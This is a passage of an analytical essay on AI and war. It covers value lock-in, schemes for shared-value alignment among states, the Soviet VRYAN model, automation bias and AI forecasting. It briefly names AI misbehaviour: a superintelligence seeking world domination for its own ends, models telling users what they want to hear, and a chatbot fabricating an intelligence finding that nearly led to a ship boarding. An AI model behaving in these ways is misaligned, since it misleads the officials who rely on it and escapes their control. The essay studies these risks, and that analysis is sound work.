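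Succession is another obstacle to entrenching a ruler's values. If an army's AI systems obey whoever holds the presidency, the next president can give them new goals. The systems would then entrench the office's power without entrenching any one president's values, and rival factions would have even more reason to fight over the office. To entrench his values, a ruler has to make the systems loyal to himself or to a fixed text, and his likely successors would have strong reasons to oppose that.

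Foreign rivals might overturn an entrenched regime, as they did Hitler's, or outgrow it. As long as several great powers remain, none of them can lock in its values worldwide. But nuclear weapons limit this protection. If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, no outsider can safely invade a nuclear-armed dictatorship. The world could then contain several entrenched regimes, each safe from the others and from its own people.

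Societies have also escaped earlier technologies of control. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI will not change this, because any system that predicts who is dangerous must either accuse many innocent people or miss real opponents. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others. The police will create new enemies if they pursue everyone flagged, but they may miss the real threats if they raise the threshold. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home.

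Their cases suggest this is a real weakness. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest, and people learned from this that the system was a political tool. Protests against pandemic controls spread to several Chinese cities that November, and Beijing soon lifted most of the restrictions. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop millions from protesting in January 2026.

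The Iranian government survived by shooting protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It needed men who were willing to fire, and it also brought in foreign militias. A ruler with armed machines that obeyed him would not have to find such men or predict who was going to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a strong case that surveillance alone won't keep a regime in power, but they do less to answer the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* about who carries out the orders.

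Some entrenchment may also be desirable. Many constitutions make basic rights harder to repeal than ordinary laws, and most people would be glad if slavery could never return. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in worse values later. They suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would entrench a procedure for making decisions, but its policies could still change. But the same technical methods could preserve a dictator's ideology as well as a voting system, and whoever built the institution would decide who could vote.

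## The case for systems aligned with values that several states share

States would have less to fear from a powerful AI system if no single state had chosen its values. Several states could choose the values together, or the system could infer them from what the people of those states want. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested ways to do this, but mostly for humanity as a whole or for one person's conscience, so their proposals need adapting for governments. The proposals differ in whose views they start from, how they combine those views, and what the system then does.

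### Three blocs without a majority

Suppose three blocs of states plan to share a governance system. All of them want it to uphold human rights, equal economic development and non-interference in other states' affairs, but they disagree about which should come first. If a poor state were persecuting a minority, a system that put human rights first would impose sanctions, one that put development first would keep sending aid, and one that put non-interference first would leave the state alone. The table shows how much each bloc would value each priority, out of 10.

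| | Non-interference first | Rights first | Development first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| **Bloc 2** | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| **Bloc 3** | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer non-interference to rights, blocs 1 and 2 prefer rights to development, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer development to non-interference. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the blocs first decide between rights and development, rights wins and then loses to non-interference. If they first decide between non-interference and rights, non-interference wins and then loses to development.

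Counting people instead of blocs might break the cycle. If bloc 1 had 60 per cent of the population and its people shared its ranking, non-interference would beat both alternatives. But the other blocs would foresee this and insist on one vote per bloc. Changing the voting rule would not remove the difficulty either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points to results from Condorcet to Kenneth Arrow showing that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

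### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence should work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's "volition" is for box B. Similarly, if a public demands an invasion only because it wrongly believes its neighbour is hiding missiles, the system would conclude that the public doesn't want the invasion.

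The system would also estimate how people's views would change as they lived and argued with each other. It would then act on wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky intends the system to be temporary. Its main task would be to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution.

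The system would first check whether the three blocs' rankings depend on mistakes. Bloc 1 might put non-interference first only because it expects its rivals to use human rights as a pretext for invasion. If the bloc learned that they wouldn't, and moved rights to the top, rights would beat both alternatives. If the cycle remained, the system would not try to settle which value should come first. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, says that an AI should act where people's wishes agree and not meddle where they don't. Such an AI might therefore prevent a nuclear war but take no position on sanctions.

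Yudkowsky hopes that rivals could accept this method before they know what it will produce. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to build a machine that weighs the evidence. Similarly, states that disagree about justice might agree to count everyone's considered wishes, since each would want the same from an enemy that built the system first.

This is more persuasive to peoples than to governments. A dictator would count as one person among billions, and he may suspect that his subjects would want him gone if they knew more, so he would have good reason to oppose the project. No one knows how to carry out the extrapolation, either. Yudkowsky thinks it is far too difficult a goal for a project's first superhuman AI and would start with a system that performs some limited task.

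### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

Gabriel's more modest aim is to find principles that people with different moralities could regard as fair. He argues that even if one state discovered the true morality, it probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so building that morality into powerful AI would mean imposing it on them. He explores three ways to find fair principles.

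One is overlapping consensus, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. It starts from what people already believe and keeps the principles they all accept, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the leading candidate, because people have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to defend them. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. All three blocs might agree that the state must not massacre its minority, and the system could act on that, but they would still disagree about sanctions.

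Rawls's veil of ignorance starts instead from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in the world or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want people to keep some control over it and the worst-off to benefit. If someone behind the veil is equally likely to belong to each bloc, the table gives them an expected 6.3 from putting rights first, 6 from development and 5.7 from non-interference. Putting rights first is also best for whichever bloc does worst, which gets 3, compared with 2 under development and 1 under non-interference.

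The veil breaks the tie only because it uses the strength of each bloc's preferences, which the blocs can misreport. If bloc 3, which prefers development, says that it values rights-first at 0 instead of 3, the average score for rights-first falls to 5.3 and the lowest to 0. Development then wins on both measures.

The remaining route is social choice, which combines people's individual views. A system could do this continuously by tracking people's preferences, but Gabriel warns that these are often inconsistent and sometimes malicious. Alternatively, people could discuss and vote on the system's highest-level principles, as they would on a constitution, and leave the details to the system. The three blocs' votes would still form a cycle unless the discussion changed someone's ranking.

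### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested a method for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, though he called it "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it was exactly correct. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision. Gabriel objects that this would not settle disagreements with other people, who might find different theories plausible. Giving the seats to governments instead of theories would bring those people into the bargaining, but somebody would have to decide how many seats each government gets.

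Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend that delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If the three blocs have equal seats and each votes for its favourite, every option has a one-third chance. The expected value is then 6 for bloc 1, about 5.7 for bloc 2 and about 6.3 for bloc 3. A delegate might then propose that the system stay out of other states' affairs except to stop mass killing, and that rich states fund development. If each bloc values this proposal at 7, all three do better by voting for it than they could expect to do in the lottery.

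A parliament that votes on one pair of options at a time still produces the cycle, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. If delegates considered many decisions together, they could trade concessions. For example, Bloc 1 might accept rights-first on aid in return for non-interference on borders. But the more decisions they combine, the harder it is to work out what the parliament would do.

The lottery would also be harder to run with real governments than with imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord would let the delegates believe in the lottery but give victory to the option with the most votes, to avoid the risk of picking something almost nobody wants. Real governments would soon find out, and a large bloc would then have little reason to compromise with a small one. If the lottery were real, a bloc that lost the draw might refuse to accept the result, which would be another commitment problem.

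A lottery also gives too much power to anyone who truly wants to harm the others. Yudkowsky accepts this objection, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 99 states would each gain 1 from a good outcome, while one state would like to make each of them lose 100. If the fallback is a lottery with equal chances, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would give up almost everything to avoid the lottery. A fallback in which the system does nothing would give the hostile state much less to bargain with.

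### Agreeing on permitted goals before deployment

States could avoid ranking their values by negotiating a list of permitted uses before any of them deployed very powerful AI. The negotiations would start from governments' demands, and each government could reject the list. They would also agree not to deploy a system until its developers had shown that it would keep to the list.

States would probably agree easily on research into medicine and clean energy. Most would refuse to let a rival's system spread the rival ruler's ideology. Some uses would be harder to classify, because physics research could lead to new weapons, and technology for deflecting an asteroid could also be a threat. The three blocs could let their system monitor a ceasefire without deciding how it should treat a persecuted minority. Limiting the system in this way would reduce their disagreements but also make it less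 useful to them.

The state closest to deployment would have the least reason to negotiate, unless it feared sabotage or war. It would also have to convince the others that it was keeping to the agreed values. The states could build the system together in one laboratory, or use hardware that runs only with permission from all of them, much as some weapons need two people to unlock them.

Any state outside the agreement could still build whatever it liked. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent arms races in AI weapons, because if one country builds them, others have a reason to follow. This claim is slightly too strong, because a hold-out with neither advanced chips nor a powerful patron would not frighten other states. An agreement among all the states capable of building such systems might therefore be enough.

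### A peace treaty meant to influence a superintelligence

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) call for states to agree on peace as a minimum common value. They fear that a state will use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence will fight to dominate the world for its own ends. Another state that feared either outcome might attack before the system was ready. Even if programmers gave a system values meant for all humanity, Carayannis and Draper expect that politicians would replace those values with their own.

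A working group of academics and peace campaigners has drafted the treaty. States that joined would promise not to declare or engage in war with other states, including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war and any war enhanced by AI. They would take complaints about breaches to the United Nations, teach peace in their schools and aim for a steady fall in deaths from armed conflict, which would be tracked under the treaty. The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. An optional protocol would commit states to end civil wars through arbitration by a peace commission. A separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention would ban states from developing or keeping cyberweapons, or weapons based on human-level or superhuman AI.

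The treaty doesn't rank the three blocs' priorities, but it isn't quite neutral between them. Its ban on war would stop bloc 2 from using force to protect a persecuted minority abroad without UN approval, which is close to what bloc 1 wants. The optional protocol would help if the persecution had led to a civil war, but only in a state that had accepted the protocol.

Carayannis and Draper base their hopes on "conforming instrumentalism", a theory of why states join treaties about war. Realists say states sign when it suits them and ignore the treaty when it doesn't. Others think states want rules that make everyone's behaviour more predictable, or want to belong to a respectable group. Mantilla (2017) studied British and American archives to learn why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and concluded that officials considered their national interests but also worried about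 world opinion. British officials thought "a civilized state" should lead on such a treaty, and this outweighed their doubts about whether it was practical. The Americans wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union did, but failed.

On this theory, states might join the peace treaty partly to gain prestige and avoid shame. Carayannis and Draper extend the theory to a superintelligence, which they think could take the treaty as evidence that humanity as a whole wants peace. If its government ordered it to conquer the world, it might conclude that politicians had corrupted its values, and refuse. It might also fear that other states would shun it and its country. Carayannis and Draper also suggest inviting the superintelligence to sign the treaty.

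This could work only if the system cared about what humanity wants, or about its own standing among states. It would also have to treat the treaty as better evidence of human wishes than its government's orders, its training and the world's military budgets. And the government that controlled it would have to leave those attitudes in place, although Carayannis and Draper expect politicians to interfere with them. Carayannis and Draper admit that there is probably little hope if the system takes a purely realist view of the world.

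The last step of their argument is the weakest. States conform because they need trade, allies and a good reputation, but a superintelligence strong enough to conquer the world might need none of these. If its designers had already made it care about human wishes, they would have solved most of the problem without the treaty. It would also know that Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war, in 1928 and later went to war anyway. The treaty is more likely to succeed by changing what governments order and what engineers agree to build. States that wanted a machine to obey the treaty could build treaty-following AI instead of hoping that the machine would choose to comply.

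Carayannis and Draper also mention Yamakawa's (2019) suggestion that AI systems from different countries or regions could keep the peace together if they all shared some minimum value. Each state could then keep its own system and its own views on rights and development, as long as every system refused to help start a war. That would be easier to negotiate than a single shared system, but each state would have to check every other state's system.

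### Can AI help people find common ground?

There is some evidence that AI can help people who disagree to find common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to mediate between members of a group. After members give their opinions, one language model drafts statements on behalf of the group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. Members then criticise the best draft and receive a revised one.

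Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and published the results in 2024. Participants' views moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator, and the revised statements included criticisms from the minority. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest advantage, since we would expect about 50 per cent if the two were equally good. But the machine used language models from 2023, and today's are much more capable.

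A machine can also take in far more opinions than a human mediator, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) points out this limit and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. People may not welcome AI's involvement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a later study in which participants, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would run. The study didn't show them what an AI mediator could produce, so a good demonstration might have changed some minds.

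Scholars also disagree about whether a mediator should aim for consensus. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation, and that pursuing it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that a designer's choice of goal and training data already reflects a view of what deliberation is for.

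*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a less demanding goal, in which people can accept a statement as common ground for the sake of a conversation without believing it deeply. The AI mediator can also help them see where they disagree, so that they can vote or negotiate on those points.

### From citizens to governments

This kind of common ground suits diplomacy because two governments can accept the same sentence in a ceasefire without sharing a view of history. An AI system that could draft hundreds of versions and predict each side's reaction might find acceptable wording that tired negotiators had missed.

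But the people in the Habermas Machine study lived in one country and spoke for themselves. They lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a foreign minister who did so might lose his job. They also had little reason to misrepresent their views, but a government that knew how the machine worked could exaggerate its objections to get better terms, as bloc 3 did. And a state can carry out a policy its citizens agree on, but no higher authority makes two states keep a bargain. A mediator would therefore help most when a bargaining range exists and the two sides haven't found a deal within it. A trial with officials from rival states, in which each side could gain by bluffing, would be a much better test of the machine's value in preventing wars.

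### Whoever writes the values

The most obvious objection to aligning a system with shared values is that whoever drafts the values controls the system. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to have a larger say than anyone else, but he conceded that their choice of starting point could greatly affect humanity's future. In his later account, he worries that most people's considered wishes might be monstrous, such as a willingness to enslave artificial beings. He therefore suggests giving the AI project's contributors a veto, based on what they would want if they knew more.

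If the contributors rejected the result, the system would try again without the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's wishes if they had the power to. If the contributors rejected that too, it would shut down. This veto is a sensible precaution against disaster, but if all the contributors came from one country, such as the United States or China, only citizens of that country would have it.

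Letting people inspect the result before it takes effect creates a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks building such a system and being horrified to find that its future contained no glorious deaths in battle. They would keep their own values in force if they could cancel it, but might miss a fatal error if they couldn't look. He considers letting one trusted person answer only yes or no, which would limit but not remove the temptation to preserve existing values.

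Another objection is that shared wording can hide disagreement. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents. They found that these were converging on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Yang finds the same pattern between governments in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*. China's ethical norms for AI list fairness, privacy and controllability, which Western governments also endorse, but China's rules for AI also appeal to national sovereignty and "core socialist values".

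Negotiators could expose such disagreements by working through cases before they signed. The three blocs might all accept a system that "protects human dignity" until they saw what it would do about the persecuted minority. But working through cases would make agreement harder, because each bloc would know what it stood to lose. Yudkowsky's method is attractive to rivals partly because nobody knows the outcome in advance. For a system with authority over war, it seems better to argue early, even if fewer states sign.

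### Loyal to a public that wants war

A system can also reflect the values of the public it serves and still be dangerous to others. Gabriel notes that decent people often come into conflict because they disagree about what is right, so aligning each national system with its own society's sense of justice would not guarantee peace. Suppose 80 per cent of people in each of two states believe that a border province rightfully belongs to their state. Systems that reflected each public's values might advise both governments not to compromise.

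If the two populations are the same size, a system that counted the wishes of both would find no majority for either claim, but it might find that most people on each side would rather divide the province than fight over it. Yudkowsky's method would also discount support for war based on false beliefs, though some people might still want the war after learning the truth. A firm limit, such as a ban on attacking another state, would give more protection than counting wishes, because it would hold even if a large majority wanted to break it.

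### Ratification, amendment and expiry

The best answer to the fear of a hidden controller is to let states approve the system's values, change them and withdraw their consent. If every parliament had to ratify the principles, the drafters could not impose them alone. But ratification protects only states that have a real choice. Forty of the UN's 193 members could bring the peace treaty into force without any great power. A shared governance system might also affect states that refused to join, or small states that joined because they depended on a larger neighbour.

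Rules for amendment would make lock-in less likely by letting later generations correct mistakes, but the three blocs would have trouble agreeing on them. Suppose the system starts by ranking non-interference first. If any two blocs can amend the ranking, blocs 2 and 3 will put development first, blocs 1 and 2 will replace it with rights, and blocs 1 and 3 will then restore non-interference. If amendments have to be unanimous, bloc 1 can veto the first change, and the original ranking stays in force. The blocs could instead let a majority change the ranking only once every ten years, which would keep the system stable for a decade at a time without fixing its values permanently.

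An expiry date would give every bloc a chance to leave. Like a joint enforcer, though, it would also let a bloc that had grown stronger reopen the terms. The blocs could prevent this by keeping the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones, but any bloc that liked the old terms could then keep them forever by refusing to agree.

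## Does AI advice improve a government's judgement?

States could agree on all of an AI adviser's values and still get bad advice from it. AI can prevent wars by informing leaders better only if it helps officials judge their rivals more accurately. Governments keep most of the evidence on this secret, but some is public, and the earliest of it dates from well before modern AI.

### A Soviet computer that measured danger

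In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told the ruling Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea, and in 1979 the KGB began using a model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review stayed secret until 2015.

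VRYAN set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. It held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. The Soviet planning ministry supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The KGB's experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a rating of 60, though they preferred 70, and they regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

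The model measured strength but not intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so a falling Soviet rating looked like a growing danger of attack, whatever the Americans were planning. The designers reportedly based the model on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, which for the Soviet Union began with a surprise invasion.

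The weights could matter as much as the data. Suppose Soviet military strength was 90 per cent of America's and Soviet economic strength was 30 per cent. If each counts for half, the rating is 60, which the KGB considered safe. If the economy counts for three-quarters, the same figures give a rating of 45, close to the critical level.

The KGB's spies were looking for the same danger. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, ordered them not to miss any preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended one. In February 1983 headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks, which included finding out how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. Many of the things they were told to look for would have been very poor signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly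 working for Britain, later recalled that his colleagues sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for, even though they didn't believe them. It is unclear how much of this reached the computer.

A more powerful computer would still have had to work with misleading evidence, some of which came from the United States. American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. An American intelligence history quoted by the National Security Archive concludes that these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". The FBI also found that American agencies had used double agents to give Soviet intelligence material that could suggest preparations for a first strike.

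### What VRYAN did to the war scare

In November 1983 NATO staff practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Some Western observers thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda, but the CIA (1997) judged that real fear was the better explanation. The National Security Archive agrees that the fear was real but finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

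It is hard to tell how much VRYAN contributed to that fear. According to a CIA account in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Andropov gave his spies their orders in the same months. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry, including President Reagan's military build-up and the new American missiles due in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of those missiles at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow, but the true range was 1,800 kilometres, which was too short.

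The Advisory Board found it unclear how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo, which received results once a month. A partly blacked-out passage refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40, but the board found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans. The board suspected that the model impressed the leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. VRYAN probably strengthened a fear its owners already had and made that fear seem like a measured result.

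People also misjudged the risk of war without computers. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies assured the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The Advisory Board concluded that the agencies had understated the risk and explained away facts that didn't fit. The American officers who ran Able Archer showed better judgement. They saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind, but the board thought they had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what such signs might mean.

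The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible interpretation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it, instead of looking for a single answer. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Soviet warnings are propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that the fear behind them is real. If ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, ignoring the warnings has an expected harm of 20. If toning down an exercise would do only 5, it is the better choice, even though the warnings are probably propaganda. VRYAN gave its users one number, but an AI adviser could make this comparison routinely.

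### The false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case involves a modern chatbot. In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in a CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the United States had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during its war with Iran. Schuler (2026) sets out the steps in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

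An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military looking like any other.

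Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. When they found that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot, they called off the operation.

All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the preparations for boarding, and one of those two and another source mentioned the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026),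 so an official account may follow.

The claim that it almost started a war is probably too strong. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute, but leaders in Beijing and Washington would still have had to decide to fight over it. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but neither side used force.

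The *Yinhe* also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. In 2002, American analysts made a much worse one when they judged that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for rockets, and the error helped justify an invasion. The question is therefore whether AI makes such mistakes more or less frequent, and one case can't answer it. Nobody outside the government knows how many accurate reports analysts have written with the same tools. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

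People were only a partial safeguard in this incident. Officials caught the error, but only after the analyst and everyone who acted on the report had missed it. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because readers normally take a well-organised report in the usual format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Here AI had produced the format, and readers had no way to know that.

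Adding reviewers does not help much if each trusts the one before. Suppose three people check a report in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance of catching an error. If they work independently, only 0.8 per cent of errors get past all three. But suppose the second and third see a polished report, assume someone has already checked it, and catch only 20 per cent of the errors that reach them. Then 12.8 per cent get through, 16 times as many.

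### How far such systems have spread

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to put leading AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military ...", according to a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Different parts of the armed forces use different tools under different safety rules, and Schuler notes that they have no single standard for checking the tools' output.

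The most important of these systems is probably Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines military data from many sources on a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the Joint Staff, the regional commands and parts of the intelligence community all use it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had about 80,000, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

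NATO bought its own version in March 2025. NATO (2026) announced in August 2026 that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, meaning it meets the technical requirements for regular use. It can run on classified networks, and Colonel Arnel David, who directs the alliance's Maven task force, said in a NATO press release quoted by Janes (2026) that NATO may now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's headquarters, was more cautious about its value, telling Janes in March, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

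Maven mainly helps armed forces plan and fight, so its spread doesn't show that AI is advising leaders on whether to go to war. But the same officers and data inform both kinds of decision. If a map shows enemy launchers moving towards a border, that information may reach a president within the hour.

Connecting data can also save lives. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an American strike in February 2026 that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. An analyst had identified the building as a school in a note, but investigators found that others had missed it and that the military's computer systems did not share information properly. A better system might have delivered the note in time.

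### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how AI advice affects decisions in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Even so, most participants reversed their decision when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

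Experience with AI seems to help people judge its advice, but only if they have enough of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer and could change it after seeing a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officials, a short training course for three million staff could increase overreliance on AI before reducing it.

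Neither experiment tested ministers or generals, who have advisers, more time and far more at stake. But trained crews have made the same mistake under pressure. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. An official who is right 70 per cent of the time will do better by always following a system that is right 90 per cent of the time than by never following it. But if people follow the system because it is usually right, they will be least prepared to challenge its errors in unusual cases, such as the start of a war.

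A government could reduce the bias by having officials record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would not have helped the participants in the drone simulation, who had already chosen before the robot gave its advice. But the record would let a second person see the disagreement and ask the official what had changed their mind.

### Losing the habit of restraint

Leaders also hold back from war because they feel responsible for it and expect to have to justify it. One argument in the collection of articles introduced by Erskine and Miller is that relying on AI could weaken both restraints. Erskine's *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024) had already described two ways this might happen.

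Leaders may feel less responsible for a decision that a respected AI system recommended, even though a machine cannot meaningfully take the blame. By contrast, a president who attacks on a general's advice can question the general and dismiss him if the advice proves wrong.

Leaders can also mistake a prediction for a fact. International law gives a state much more room to use force against an attack that is under way or about to begin than against one that might come next year. Suppose a system estimates a 70 per cent chance that a rival will attack within 12 months. That figure estimates how often an attack would follow in similar cases. It is not evidence that the rival has decided to attack, and the rival's leaders may not have discussed it. But a leader who sees the figure may treat the attack as imminent and feel entitled to strike first.

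Erskine's warning is plausible, but it rests on an argument about how people are likely to reason, and there is little direct evidence that AI has had this effect on any government. Leaders have stretched the idea of self-defence without AI, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003. The Soviet Union did not attack in 1984, although a computer rated it close to the point of danger. The strongest reason for concern is the ship incident, in which officials came close to using force based on a claim whose origin nobody had traced.

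AI could also make restraint easier. A government could require its system to present the case against each proposed use of force, including innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour. Human advisers often avoid doing this when they know what their leader wants. The system would have to avoid the same weakness, and many models also tend to tell users what they want to hear.

### How good AI forecasters have become

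The best evidence that AI could improve judgement comes from forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports that the two teams were statistically tied on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

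On the site's usual logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the correct outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher than the AI systems did, such as 61 per cent instead of 50. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to 50.1 per cent instead of 50. The professionals in these contests have strong records, and most governments would welcome having ten of them on call in every crisis. AI can now supply forecasts of close to that quality at any hour, for any number of questions.

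This matters for wars that begin with a mistake about public facts. Better forecasts might have helped the leaders who expected a short war in 1914, or those who thought Ukraine would fall in days. A ministry could also learn how far to trust a system by asking it hundreds of questions about sanctions, elections and troop movements and checking the answers. The KGB apparently never tested VRYAN this way, and hardly could have, because the model's rating of Soviet power yielded no predictions that anyone could check.

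But the questions in such contests differ from the decision to go to war in several ways, and the first is that wars are rare. Suppose one system puts the chance of war in each crisis at 2 per cent and another puts it at 8 per cent. After 20 crises without a war, either could still be right. The chance of such a run is 67 per cent if the first estimate is correct and 19 per cent if the second is. A leader might reasonably take much greater precautions at 8 per cent than at 2, yet even 20 crises might not show which figure to use. Success in forecasting common events is some reason to trust a system on rare ones, but a weaker reason than its scores suggest.

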